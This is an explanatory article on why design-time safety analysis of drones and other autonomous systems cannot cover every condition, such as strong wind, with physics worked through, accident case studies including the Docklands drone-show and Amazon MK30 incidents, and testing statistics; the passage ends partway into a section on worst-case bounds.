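# Unanticipated wind and other exceptions in autonomous systems: why design-time safety falls short and what can be done at runtime

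## How a drone meets wind, and what counts as an unanticipated exception

An autonomous system senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving cars, hospital delivery robots and a growing share of drones. At design time, before deployment, engineers analyse and test the system under conditions they have specified, such as levels of wind and rain and the weight of the payload. At runtime, the system operates in whatever conditions it encounters.

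The design envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers designed or tested the system, or for which a regulator approved it. In its operational safety objectives for drones, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) requires a flight manual that defines the environmental conditions for safe operation, including wind, rain and icing (*OSO 23*). For operations in the middle and higher risk classes, the aircraft must also be designed to perform as intended in those conditions (*OSO 24*).

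An unanticipated exception is a condition that a system meets in operation but whose size, rate of change or kind its design did not allow for. Wind acting on a small drone is the leading example, and the problem is becoming more common as fleets grow. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration projection of 2.6 million commercial drones by 2035, three times the present number.

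Machine learning can shift some of the work of designing a drone's controller from design time to runtime. *A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs* (Sönmez, Rutherford and Valavanis, 2024) defines offline learning as training that ends before operation, after which the learned controller never changes. In online learning, the controller keeps changing in flight. A drone that learns online can therefore revise some of the design-time assumptions that a drone trained offline carries into every flight.

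### How a quadrotor holds its place

A quadrotor's four rotors all push along the same axis, at right angles to its frame, so it has to tilt to move sideways or resist a sideways push. In *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, Folk (2026) models the thrust of each rotor on a rotary-wing drone as proportional to the square of its rotation speed. The flight controller tilts the frame by speeding up the rotors on one side and slowing those on the other, and part of the thrust then points against the wind.

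If the vehicle is treated as a single point with mass m, its motion follows

m a = m g + T + F

where a is its acceleration, g is gravity, T is the thrust and F is the force of the wind. All four are vectors, with a direction as well as a size. *Design and Implementation of a High-Precision Wind-Estimation UAV with Onboard Sensors* (2025) starts from the same equation, with a general "external force" in the place of F. Control engineers call F a disturbance: a force or other influence on the system that its controller did not command.

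A drone that hovers in a steady horizontal wind has no acceleration, so the forces must cancel. The vertical part of the thrust carries the weight W, and the horizontal part equals the wind force. With a tilt angle θ from the vertical, and with T and F now standing for sizes alone,

T cos θ = W and T sin θ = F

which gives

tan θ = F / W and T / W = √(1 + (F / W)²).

A drone hovering in an 8 m/s wind tilts as much as one flying at 8 m/s through still air, because only its speed relative to the air matters. *Cable Optimization and Drag Estimation for Tether-Powered Multirotor UAVs* (2025) applies the same balance of forces to forward flight and notes that the tilt at a given airspeed changes with the drone's mass. A heavier drone of the same shape and size leans less, though it has less thrust to spare.

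The wind force itself grows roughly with the square of the airspeed v:

F ≈ ½ ρ A v²

where ρ is the density of the air and A is an effective drag area that combines the vehicle's size and shape. Four times the wind speed therefore means sixteen times the force. For an aircraft of a few kilograms, Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, describe the disturbance as negligible at 3 m/s and dominant at 12 m/s. The square law is an approximation. Some drag models use a term proportional to speed instead, and the drag area is not really a constant either. Al Tasim and Sun give their simulated quadrotor an area of 0.038 m² in the horizontal plane and 0.10 m² along the vertical axis, so a drone that leans hard turns more of its broad face into the wind.

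### Where the thrust runs out

In *BRACE*, Choi, Schmid and colleagues (2026) flew a palm-sized 27-gram quadrotor through the air from four blowers and calculated from the flight logs that the sideways force was between 0.2 and 0.6 times the vehicle's weight. To balance a wind force of 0.6 times its weight, the drone must tilt about 31 degrees and produce only 17 percent more thrust than it needs to hover in still air.

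Now let the wind rise. The values below follow from the two formulas above, with the drag area held constant.

| Wind speed, relative to the first case | Wind force / weight | Tilt needed | Thrust needed / weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 9° | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 31° | 1.17 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 53° | 1.68 |
| 1.7 | 1.73 | 60° | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 67° | 2.6 |

Up to the first case, the wind adds little to the thrust the drone needs. Beyond that the requirement climbs steeply, and doubling the wind raises it from 1.17 to 2.6 times the drone's weight. A drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2, meaning that its rotors at full speed can lift twice its weight, reaches its limit at 1.7 times the original wind. At twice the original wind it cannot stay in place even by giving up height, because its full thrust directed sideways would be 2.0 W against a wind force of 2.4 W. It can still hold its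 height if it drifts. It accelerates downwind until its speed relative to the air is low enough for the thrust to balance the wind force, then moves over the ground at about 15 percent of the wind speed. This drift may be harmless over an empty field, but in a street or in formation with other drones it can end in a collision.

No control software can remove this limit. Better software can find the right tilt sooner and waste less thrust on the way, but the motors, rotors and battery determine the largest available T. Choi and colleagues prove a more general result for a vehicle with bounded actuators and a mathematical condition that keeps it clear of obstacles. They show that there is a threshold for the size of the disturbance. Below it, some permitted command satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe region. Above it, there is a place and a wind direction for which no permitted command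 does. The threshold depends on the dynamics, the safety condition and the actuator limits, and Choi and colleagues point out that it does not depend on the controller. Software can still choose a route where the margin is larger.

Real drones usually reach their limit at a lower wind force than the table suggests, because designers also cap the tilt in software. In the simulation by Al Tasim and Sun, thrust can rise to 2.5 times the hovering value, enough to balance a wind force of 2.29 W. But their conventional controller limits tilt to 35 degrees, which at constant height balances only 0.70 W. The simulated tracking controller of Choi and colleagues has a cap of 25 degrees, which balances 0.47 W, while the wind forces in two of their three test environments range up to about 0.5 W. The drone therefore could not hold its position against the strongest of those winds, however much thrust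 its motors had in reserve. An engineer can raise the cap, but that leaves a smaller reserve for steering, because a quadrotor turns by running its rotors at different speeds. When all four are at full speed, it can turn only by slowing some of them and losing lift.

The point-mass equation also has no term for rotation, but wind turns a drone as well as pushing it. In a crosswind, the blades meet the air at different speeds and angles as they go round, which produces a torque that lifts the nose. *Direct Rotor Thrust Sensing and Feedback Control for Disturbance Rejection of Multirotors* (2026) describes a test of this on a two-rotor rig. The torque appeared when the wind reached about 6 m/s. A conventional controller, which regulates rotor speed, overcorrected until the rig had struck both ends of its range of motion. A controller that measured thrust directly kept the pitch within 10 degrees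 under the same conditions. So a drone can lose control of its attitude in a wind that its thrust could easily balance. Better sensing and software can fix this kind of failure, but they can't raise the thrust limit.

### Exceptions of size, of rate and of kind

Unanticipated exceptions come in three grades, and they call for different remedies.

An exception of size is a condition of a listed kind that goes beyond its listed range. In 2023, for example, a light show in Melbourne's Docklands lost 427 of its 500 drones after they met wind of more than twice their published limit of 8 m/s, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). Because wind force grows with the square of wind speed, the force was more than four times what it would have been at the limit. Most small drones have limits of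 roughly this size. *Agile and Cooperative Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load* (2025) puts 15 m/s above the maximum wind resistance of most commercial quadrotors.

An exception of rate is a condition of a listed kind that changes faster than the design assumed. It can occur even when every value stays within the listed range. A limit in metres per second restricts the wind's speed but not how quickly that speed changes, and a controller needs time to detect an error, tilt the frame and change the rotor speeds.

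*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports wind-tunnel flights that help separate the effect of wind speed from the effect of how quickly it changes. A 2.6 kg quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2.2 flew a figure-of-eight, first in steady winds and then in a wind that swung between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s about every six seconds. One of the controllers was a conventional design that corrects for wind by slowly accumulating its past error. Its mean position error was 14.7 cm in a steady 8.5 m/s wind and 21.6 cm in a steady 12.1 m/s wind. In the swinging wind the error was 28.2 cm, although that wind never reached 12.1 m/s, so the rate of change affected this controller more than the wind speed did.

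O'Connell and colleagues' own learning-based controller, Neural-Fly, showed the opposite pattern, with a tracking error of 8.7 cm in the steady 12.1 m/s wind and 6.9 cm in the swinging wind. They had trained it only on steady winds up to 6.1 m/s, so the steady test exceeded its training conditions in wind speed, and the swinging test exceeded them in both speed and rate of change. Which of the two matters more evidently depends as much on the controller as on the wind. These exceptions were also staged in a wind tunnel, and the drone had enough thrust to withstand the tunnel's strongest wind.

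An exception of kind is a condition that nobody listed. Suppose the manual covers wind, rain and icing, and a firefighter's hose sprays the drone as it passes a burning building. The drone hasn't exceeded any limit, because the manual doesn't set one for hoses. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020) gives reasons to doubt that an engineer could predict every condition an autonomous system may encounter. Manufacturers sell the same system all over the world, including for use in surroundings its developers have never seen. Rich environments produce exponentially many combinations of actions and circumstances, more than any testing tool can work through, and new things keep appearing after the system has left the factory.

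Wind is usually an exception of size or rate. Every drone designer knows that wind exists, and most manuals give a figure for it, but the designer cannot know what the wind will be at a particular street corner on a particular afternoon. Calling a gust "unforeseeable" confuses this gap in knowledge with not knowing that such an event could happen at all. Wind is a much more tractable problem than the fire hose because it can be measured and compared with a known figure, and its forces follow known equations. A method that copes well with wind has therefore shown that it can handle an unfamiliar value of a familiar quantity, which is only weak evidence that it can handle events of an unlisted kind.

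*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes a distinction that applies to all three grades, between a system that has left its operating envelope and one whose envelope the engineers have modelled wrongly. If the drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2 loses a fifth of its thrust to worn propellers, the strongest wind it can hold against drops by about 15 percent, but the limit published in the manual stays the same. In wind just below that limit, the worn drone may drift exactly as a sound one would in a gale. The sound drone should get out of the wind, whereas the worn one should be repaired, and no one should rely on the published limit until then.

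### Seconds, minutes and hours

Wind changes on several time scales at once, and a remedy that suits one of them can be useless on another.

According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary, a gust usually lasts less than 20 seconds, and winds are gustiest over rough land and near high buildings, where many delivery and inspection drones are meant to work. US observers report gusts when the peaks reach at least 16 knots (8.2 m/s) and are at least 9 knots above the lulls. A wind that varies between 7 and 16 knots barely meets both criteria, but it changes the force on a hovering drone about fivefold, and its peaks exceed an 8 m/s limit.

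The reported gust speed can be lower than the peak wind that hits the drone. The World Meteorological Organization's *Wind gust* defines a gust as the highest value of a 3-second running average, and a sharper peak can come and go within those three seconds. The 100-hertz controller that Al Tasim and Sun simulate runs 300 cycles in that time. Only the fast inner loops of the flight controller can respond to a gust in time, because forecasts and human pilots are too slow. Engineers test those loops beforehand against statistical models of turbulence.

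Over a minute or so, the wind a drone meets changes mainly because the drone is moving. Buildings divert the wind and squeeze it into channels where it speeds up, as Folk describes, so two neighbouring streets can have different winds at the same moment. A drone flying at 10 m/s passes a 100-metre block in ten seconds. If it leaves the shelter of a wall and crosses a 5-metre-wide edge into fast air, it meets the whole change in half a second, which makes it an exception of rate even when the wind at each fixed point is steady.

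A drone can respond to wind at this scale by choosing where to fly. Folk argues that urban wind requires a planner that updates its route more than once a second. Choi and colleagues use a planner that picks a new short path twice a second and a tracking controller that sends commands 40 times a second to follow it.

Weather changes over hours. A storm front can turn a calm morning into a gusty afternoon, and a drone that took off well within its operating envelope may have to fly home outside it. Operators have time to check forecasts, take new measurements and decide whether to launch, wait or recall the drone, but they may miss the change if nobody checks the weather again after take-off.

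Testing before deployment cannot cover all these combinations, so Butler and colleagues recommend that certification rely partly on continuous monitoring instead of exhaustive testing. Monitoring is one of six functions that engineers add at runtime.

- An estimator compares the motion that a model predicts with the motion that the sensors measure, and uses the difference, called the residual, to work out the disturbance.
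- An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during flight so that its commands cancel the estimated disturbance, as far as the available thrust allows.
- A safety filter changes a command as little as possible when the original command could lead to a crash.
- A monitor checks whether a stated assumption still holds, such as wind below 8 m/s, although, as *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* points out, detecting a failure does not settle what to do about it.
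- A fallback controller, simpler than the main one and already analysed by its engineers, takes over when the main one is no longer trustworthy, for instance to land the drone, and *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) adds that it must not create a new hazard by landing on a busy road.
- A reasoning component looks for a sensible response to an event, like the fire hose, for which nobody prepared one.

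## Accidents in which conditions left the design envelope

The 500-drone swarm at Docklands in July 2023 already had some of these runtime functions. Its software estimated the wind, and every drone had several fallback modes, but the swarm still lost 427 drones. The ATSB reconstructed the accident from a screen recording, flight logs and harbour cameras, which makes it the best documented of the cases below.

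### Five hundred drones over Victoria Harbour

The swarm consisted of Damoda Newton V2.2 quadrotors, each weighing 725 grams. In a show they fly through timed waypoints as little as 1.5 metres apart and have no sensors to detect one another. They avoid collisions only by keeping to accurate positions and timing, so a wind that pushes one drone out of place also endangers its neighbours.

The crew measured the wind only at ground level, although the show was to reach a height of 126 metres. Their last reading, taken with a handheld anemometer 13 minutes before launch, was 7 m/s, just under the drones' 8 m/s limit. The pilot in command remarked that nobody had checked the conditions higher up. The copilot replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock. A forecast for Essendon Airport, 11 km away, predicted gusts of 28 knots (14.4 m/s) and severe turbulence, but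 the crew expected the wind to ease by show time.

The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single "weather drone" first. The ATSB considers it highly likely that this drone would have met the same conditions as the swarm. But the plan was an appendix to the event paperwork, the checklists did not mention it, and the pilot did not know it included this option.

The pilot was also short of time. A boat's mast stood in the planned flight path, and the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show to clear it. The ATSB estimates that someone who knew the software would have needed five minutes. The harbour authority had allowed a 15-minute closure for the 10-minute show and, according to the operator, had refused a later slot. The pilot answered "terrified" to the last checklist item before launch, which concerned their confidence, and went ahead with the launch.

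| Seconds after the launch command | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot commands the launch, at 18:30:15 |
| 10 | The motors start, and the wind readout shows 8 m/s, the drones' limit |
| 20 | The readout shows 9.9 m/s, and dozens of drones report errors |
| 56 | The swarm starts moving towards the show area, as programmed |
| 88 | The pilot tries to make the swarm loiter, but has not selected any drones |
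| 93 | A second loiter command reaches every connected drone |
| 129 | The pilot tells the copilot to cut the motors of a drone that has flown away |
| 135–155 | The ground station loses its connection to almost 400 drones |

As the swarm moved out over the water, the wind speed readout rose from 8.3 to 18.5 m/s in 40 seconds. At 18.5 m/s, wind exerts more than five times the force it does at the wind limit. Drones from the upper layers dropped into the lower ones, and at least 11 crossed the geofence, the programmed boundary of the flying area.

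A drone given the loiter command is supposed to hold its position and height, but these drones no longer could. Flight logs from the surviving aircraft show full throttle and pitch angles of up to 53 degrees. A hovering drone tilted at 53 degrees needs thrust of 1.66 times its weight to keep its height, based on the balance of forces. The manufacturer concluded that the motors could not supply enough lift. Most of the drones sank into the harbour while the pilot's screen still listed them as loitering.

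The other fallback modes were hardly better. Sending the whole swarm back to the launch point would probably have caused many collisions. A drone that drifted over the geofence would try to return, and if it failed, its software would shut down the motors. The flight limit and the protection of bystanders both relied on the assumed wind speed of 8 m/s, so the stronger wind invalidated both. The operator calculated its exclusion zone for a drone at full speed with a tailwind at the limit, which gave 70 metres for a show about 120 metres high. The pilot had left only 47 to 54 metres. The ATSB calculated that a tailwind of 16 m/s would have required more than 100 metres.

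An attack could also have put hundreds of drones out of position. In satellite-signal spoofing, an attacker jams the real navigation signal and substitutes a false one, so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. The ATSB found that the positions on the ground station's map matched camera footage of the drones, which they would not have done under spoofing. It also considered whether someone had taken control of the swarm, but every command and mode change in the recording had a known origin, and drones that an intruder had sent to new targets would probably not have reported that they were off target. Wind explains the full throttle and steep tilt as well as the position errors.

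The exception was the wind's speed rather than how quickly it rose. The wind doubled within 40 seconds, but a slow rise to 18.5 m/s would also have used up all the drones' thrust.

### A wind readout with no alarm

The pilot's screen displayed a wind reading throughout the show that could have prompted the pilot to stop it. Version 3 of the control software, which the operator had received three months earlier, calculated the wind from the drones' bank angles and motor speeds and from the gap between their planned and actual positions. It displayed the highest value in the swarm in the upper right corner, but gave no visible, audible or tactile alert when that value passed the limit.

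Neither pilot knew the readout existed. The operator had given no formal training on the new version, and the pilot in command learned about the feature from a colleague while reviewing the accident. Both pilots told the ATSB that they would have ended the show if they had seen the wind exceed the limit. The readout showed 9.9 m/s at 20 seconds, when the swarm was stacked above the launch site, 36 seconds before the drones started moving out. The first loiter command to get through came 73 seconds after that reading.

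The software raised other alerts, but they concerned symptoms. A drone more than 0.8 metres from its target triggered a "T" error, shown in blue, which meant that pilots should monitor the drone and step in only if the distance kept growing. At the worst moment, 397 drones had this error. The screen showed each affected drone in its own box, and the pop-up warnings for the whole swarm covered problems such as failed uploads and failed commands. To recognise a wind problem, the pilot had to infer a common cause from a growing number of individual faults. The copilot was assigned to watch the swarm and the surrounding airspace.

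The ATSB classed the missing alarm as a factor that increased risk, not as a contributing factor, because there was no way to establish whether an alarm would have drawn the crew's attention to both the exceedance and an unfamiliar readout, as it would have needed to. The ATSB still recommended that Damoda add an alarm, noting that crewed aircraft commonly have a stall warning even though the pilot already has an airspeed indicator. Damoda replied that an alert was technically possible and under consideration.

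An alarm at 20 seconds would also have left the pilot with a hard decision, because 500 drones were already flying in ten layers in too much wind. The operator has since made changes that let its crews act earlier. They now fly a single drone to measure the wind before a show, and they can call off the show at several points in the launch sequence.

### How Aquila's autopilot broke a wing

The drones at Docklands had too little thrust to carry out their commands. Aquila, Facebook's experimental solar-powered aircraft designed to stay in the air for 60 to 90 days, had enough control to follow its flight path, but following it broke a wing.

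The full-scale aircraft made its first flight at Yuma, Arizona, on 28 June 2016, under a test plan that set a wind limit of 7 knots (3.6 m/s). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the sequence of events in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. At 07:04 the autopilot flew a simulated landing at altitude without trouble, although the crew noticed the wind had risen above the limit. At 07:37 they commanded the real landing. On final approach, the aircraft measured winds of 12 to 18 knots.

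A gust then lifted Aquila above its glide path, the sloping line it was meant to follow to the runway. The autopilot lowered the nose to get back down, and the airspeed rose from the normal 24 knots to 28. As the aircraft rejoined the path, the autopilot began to raise the elevons, the movable surfaces on the wing that control pitch and roll. The high speed, the raised elevons and the wing's low angle to the airflow together pushed the outer wing panels down and twisted them. About five seconds after the gust, and 20 feet above the ground, the right wing failed.

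A simple equation shows why the correction added speed. For an aircraft of mass m and weight W that descends at an angle γ below the horizontal,

m × (rate of change of airspeed) = T − D + W sin γ

where T is thrust and D is drag, in steady air. The airspeed stays constant only if D − T = W sin γ. A steeper descent increases the right-hand side, so the pilot or autopilot must reduce thrust or add drag to balance it. Aquila had almost nothing left to adjust. Its motors were near idle, and its inboard propellers were already windmilling, the setting with the most drag available to the autopilot. If it descended more steeply, it had to speed up. By the same square law as for wind force, going from 24 to 28 knots raises the aerodynamic loads by about 36 percent before any movement of the elevons.

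After the gust, the autopilot therefore could not both stay on the glide path and keep the airspeed within its limit. Lowering the nose was the right response to being too high, and in calm air it would have raised the airspeed only slightly, because the height error would have been small. Facebook concluded that the autopilot had given too much priority to the glide path, and planned to add a spoiler or airbrake to later aircraft. It also planned to make the autopilot protect the airspeed limit first, even if that meant a less accurate landing or a second approach.

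The NTSB gave the probable cause as a structural failure after wind gusts "beyond the capabilities of the autopilot" took the aircraft outside its airspeed envelope, with the shortage of drag as a contributing factor. Almost all of the information behind these findings came from the operator, Facebook, so the agreement between the NTSB's account and Facebook's is not independent confirmation. The NTSB's *Docket Contents* (2016) lists a single item, an 11-page accident form for the pilot or operator to complete, and the explanation of the wing failure rests on Facebook's analysis of its own telemetry.

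Aquila met wind that was exceptional in both its strength and how fast it changed. The wind was up to two and a half times the test limit, but the simulated landing had gone normally in wind that was already too strong. The autopilot could not manage a sudden change close to the ground, and the failure came five seconds after the gust.

### A crane between two inspections

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The MK30 has six propellers and carries packages of up to five pounds, and this is its best-documented accident. The air was calm, so wind played no part, and visibility was ten miles.

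Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops every morning and again around midday. That morning they scanned at about 06:58 and found no obstruction. The crane was already on site, but its crew raised it later, between 07:30 and 08:00 (Unmanned Airspace, *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*). According to the NTSB (2025), the first drone was flying its planned route at about 200 feet when its data stopped at 09:49:03. It was then about 150 feet from the crane.

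The second drone left the delivery centre on a similar route more than seven minutes later, at 09:56:25 (NTSB, 2025). Its log shows a drop from about 200 feet to 60 feet in four seconds at 09:58. The crane operator had stopped work after the first impact and was still assessing it when the second drone struck.

The assumption that nothing tall would appear on the route between scans failed. So did the assumption that a collision would stop flights along that route before the next drone reached the danger. The NTSB's factual accounts do not include the reason the second drone took off or a probable cause for either collision.

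Amazon said its internal review had found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology, and that it had added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood* quotes that statement alongside the company's description of the MK30's perception system as "best-in-class" at detecting and avoiding obstacles. If nothing was wrong with the technology, then an MK30 with no faults can fly into a stationary crane in daylight, and safety on that route depended heavily on the rooftop scans.

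The crane was an exception because the environment changed faster than Amazon checked it. Amazon knew that new obstructions could appear and sent people to look for them, but the crane went up within about an hour after one scan and about four hours before the next was due.

### Cables, and a landing that may have worked

The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, so it descends to the height of overhead cables and climbs back up on each delivery. It has a fallback for trouble of this sort, which Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight, scans the ground with its onboard sensors and lands in a clear spot.

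Amazon tested this fallback at a range in Pendleton, Oregon, in February 2025. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how the testers placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 descended to avoid the drone and struck the cart, causing substantial damage. The testers had chosen both hazards, and the difficulty was in handling them at the same time. As with Aquila, the aircraft responded reasonably to one requirement and violated another as a result.

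On 18 November 2025, an MK30 was climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas, when it caught an overhead internet cable. Amazon told reporters that the drone then performed a safe contingent landing as designed and did not crash. Video cited in The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* shows the cable entangling one propeller, the motors shutting down and the drone making a controlled descent. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation into the wire strike, while the NTSB declined to investigate.

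People arguing over the word "crash" are treating two safeguards as one. Obstacle avoidance failed, because the drone hit the cable. If Amazon's account is right, the fallback then worked, bringing the damaged drone down without hurting anyone.

In 2026 another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while leaving a back garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and ended up on a neighbour's garage. The customer told a local television station that he had seen the drone was under the wire and would rise into it. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* quotes a preliminary FAA report that the drone also became entangled in power lines. No published finding establishes whether the fallback started, or whether it could have worked with a propeller missing.

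The cable strikes are harder to classify than the crane. Cables are an expected kind of hazard for a drone that delivers to back gardens, and Amazon claims that the MK30 can steer around clotheslines. If the cables were too thin for its sensors to detect, these were exceptions of size, unusual in that the dangerous value was small. If the sensors detected the cables but the software chose a bad route, the drone failed in conditions within its design envelope.

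### Rain and a false landing

In the disputed case, two Amazon drones shut down more than 200 feet in the air during testing in Oregon in December 2024. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* summarises Bloomberg's account of the NTSB's findings. Rain had worsened faulty readings from the drones' lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a software change had made the sensors more sensitive. The software wrongly registered a landing and switched off the propellers.

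Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had removed the "squat switches" of earlier models, metal prongs that physically confirmed contact with the ground. Without them, the drone relied on its sensors alone to detect landing. Bloomberg attributes the false landing signal to the NTSB, but the suggestion that the old switches would have prevented the crashes is an inference. Amazon rejects it, calling the reporting "misleading" and objecting to its assumption about replacing one system with another.

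Switching off the motors after landing protects people from spinning propellers, but it depends entirely on the landing signal being correct. A second sensor of the same type would have added little protection, because the same rain could have caused false readings in both. A contact switch fails for different reasons. This supports keeping different kinds of sensor, although it does not prove that the switches would have worked in this accident.

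By Bloomberg's account, this case comes closest to an exception of kind. Rain is a familiar hazard, but the danger here was a false ground reading in mid-air, which the software could only treat as real.

### Vivid Sydney, where the cause is still open

In another drone show accident, on 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell during a display over the harbour at Cockle Bay, part of the Vivid Sydney festival. Six of them landed on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. Nelson's *Earth-Bound* (2026) reports that the organisers replaced the remaining shows with fireworks.

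The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off, according to a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*. It said that the change made some drones' positions less accurate, that those drones began automatic landings, and that the pilots then stopped the rest in mid-air, assessed the situation and sent them home. Skymagic also said that no drone had left the show's safety boundary and that it did not suspect foul play, though it was still looking into all possibilities.

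None of this is an official finding. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and listed it for completion in the last quarter of the year. Its case page classifies the accident under collision with terrain and data link, but gives no cause. The accident's resemblance to Docklands is not evidence that wind caused it.

If Skymagic is right, the accident was probably an exception of rate, since show crews check for radio interference before launch and this change came afterwards. The stop command would also have been more likely to work than at Docklands. A drone with a reliable position fix and spare thrust can hover while its pilot decides what to do, and by Skymagic's account the unaffected drones did hover.

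### The flights that nobody investigates

All these investigations began with a failure. They can establish the order of events, and sometimes which assumption gave way first, but they cannot establish how often a defence works. For that, one needs the number of times a system met an exception and came through it. If E is the number of exceptions that a fleet meets and A is the number that end in an accident, then

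share handled safely = 1 − A / E

and accident reports supply only A. The MK30's crane and cable collisions make A equal to 4. If the fleet had met 40 dangerous obstacles in all, its defences would have handled 90 percent of them, and if it had met 40,000, they would have handled 99.99 percent. Amazon says that it flies nearly 6,000 times a day, but that figure can't stand in for E, because it doesn't show how many flights had an obstacle in the way. Even A is uncertain, since an incident without injuries may never receive a full investigation. The NTSB passed over the Waco strike, which reached the public through a report by the broadcaster CNBC.

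Before the Docklands accident, the pilot in command had flown more than 30 shows without incident, and the company had never cancelled one because of wind. The ATSB considers that this history made a bad outcome seem less likely to the pilot. But successful shows are evidence about the risk of flying in strong wind only if some of them took place in strong wind.

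## Why analysis at design time cannot cover every condition

Before a drone enters service, its engineers can simulate it, test-fly it, calculate whether it would survive a worst case, and prove mathematically that it meets a requirement. All four methods find faults, but none covers every condition. Engineers cannot simulate every case, and test flights seldom encounter rare events. A worst-case calculation depends on engineers correctly identifying the worst case, and a proof holds only while its assumptions are true.

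### More cases than anyone can run

Suppose engineers describe a delivery flight by ten factors, among them wind speed, wind direction, rain, payload, battery charge and propeller wear, and pick five levels for each. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need about 18.6 years to run them all.

This figure alone proves little, because a thousand computers would finish the simulations in a week. Engineers can also run far fewer cases. A few dozen well-chosen simulations can include every pair of factor levels at least once, which is enough if every failure comes from one factor or from two acting together. They may miss a fault that needs three factors at once.

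Adding factors soon cancels the gain from more computers. Five more factors at five levels each would turn the week into 58 years. The order in which wind speeds arrive also matters, so wind is more than a single factor with five levels. If the wind can take any of five speeds in each second, a one-minute flight has 5⁶⁰ possible wind histories, or about 10⁴². Most of them differ only slightly, and a drone usually responds to similar gusts in similar ways, so a modest sample can represent many of them. Such sampling becomes unreliable where software switches modes, for instance where a reading just past a threshold causes the drone to register a landing and stop its motors.

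All these counts assume a complete list of factors. Marron, Limonad, Pollack and Harel argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that no such list exists. Three of their five reasons are combinations, worldwide sales and new inventions. The fourth is that developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money, and rely on something else to deal with them, such as help from people nearby. The fifth is that attackers look for weaknesses the developers did not prepare for.

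Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A developer with more money could restore the events it cut from the list to save money. New inventions are a harder problem, because developers could not have included them at design time, and owners may never install the update that covers them. Attackers undermine any argument from low probability, because a combination of conditions that would occur by chance once in ten million flights can occur on the next flight after someone discovers it. Marron and colleagues do not estimate how often unpredicted events occur. Many people would accept the risk if a drone met a dangerous one only once in ten million flights, so it matters whether testing could establish such a figure.

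### What a clean record shows

Let each flight fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The Docklands pilot's record of more than 30 shows without incident therefore ruled out only failure rates above roughly 10 percent per show.

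Showing with 95% confidence that a drone fails less than once in a million flights takes about three million flights without a failure. At the nearly 6,000 flights a day that Amazon reports, that would take about 500 days. A single failure in n flights raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a software change that affects safety should, strictly speaking, restart the count.

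The trials must also be independent. The 427 drones lost at Docklands all met the same wind within minutes, so they are closer to one failed trial than to 427. By the same reasoning, 500 drones that fly together safely on a calm evening add little more than one successful trial.

The rule also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test flights. If 3,000 flights are completed without a failure, but only 30 of them were in wind above 10 m/s, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent overall but 3/30, or about 10 percent, in strong wind. If the operator then moves to a coast where a third of flights meet such wind, the overall failure rate could be around 3 percent, thirty times the original bound, and still be consistent with the tests.

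More testing helps if the dangers are few and common, but it hardly helps if they are many and rare. Koopman (2018) illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary self-driving cars, each of which meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
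| Kinds that appear in testing | All of them, about ten times each | About 1 percent |
| Result of fixing everything found | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

The second car is almost as dangerous after testing as before. Koopman made up these figures to illustrate the principle, and he suggests only with a question mark that real roads resemble the second case. For drones, the answer probably depends on the hazard. Wind resembles the first car's surprises, because every flight encounters some wind and engineers can reproduce the rare strong winds in a wind tunnel. Cranes and fire hoses look more like the second car's surprises. Simulation does not fill that gap because, as Koopman notes, it tests only what somebody has thought of.

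### The price of a worst-case bound

In a worst-case calculation, engineers choose a disturbance bound, the largest disturbance they assume can occur, and check that the drone stays safe under it. They don't need to count cases or sample flights.

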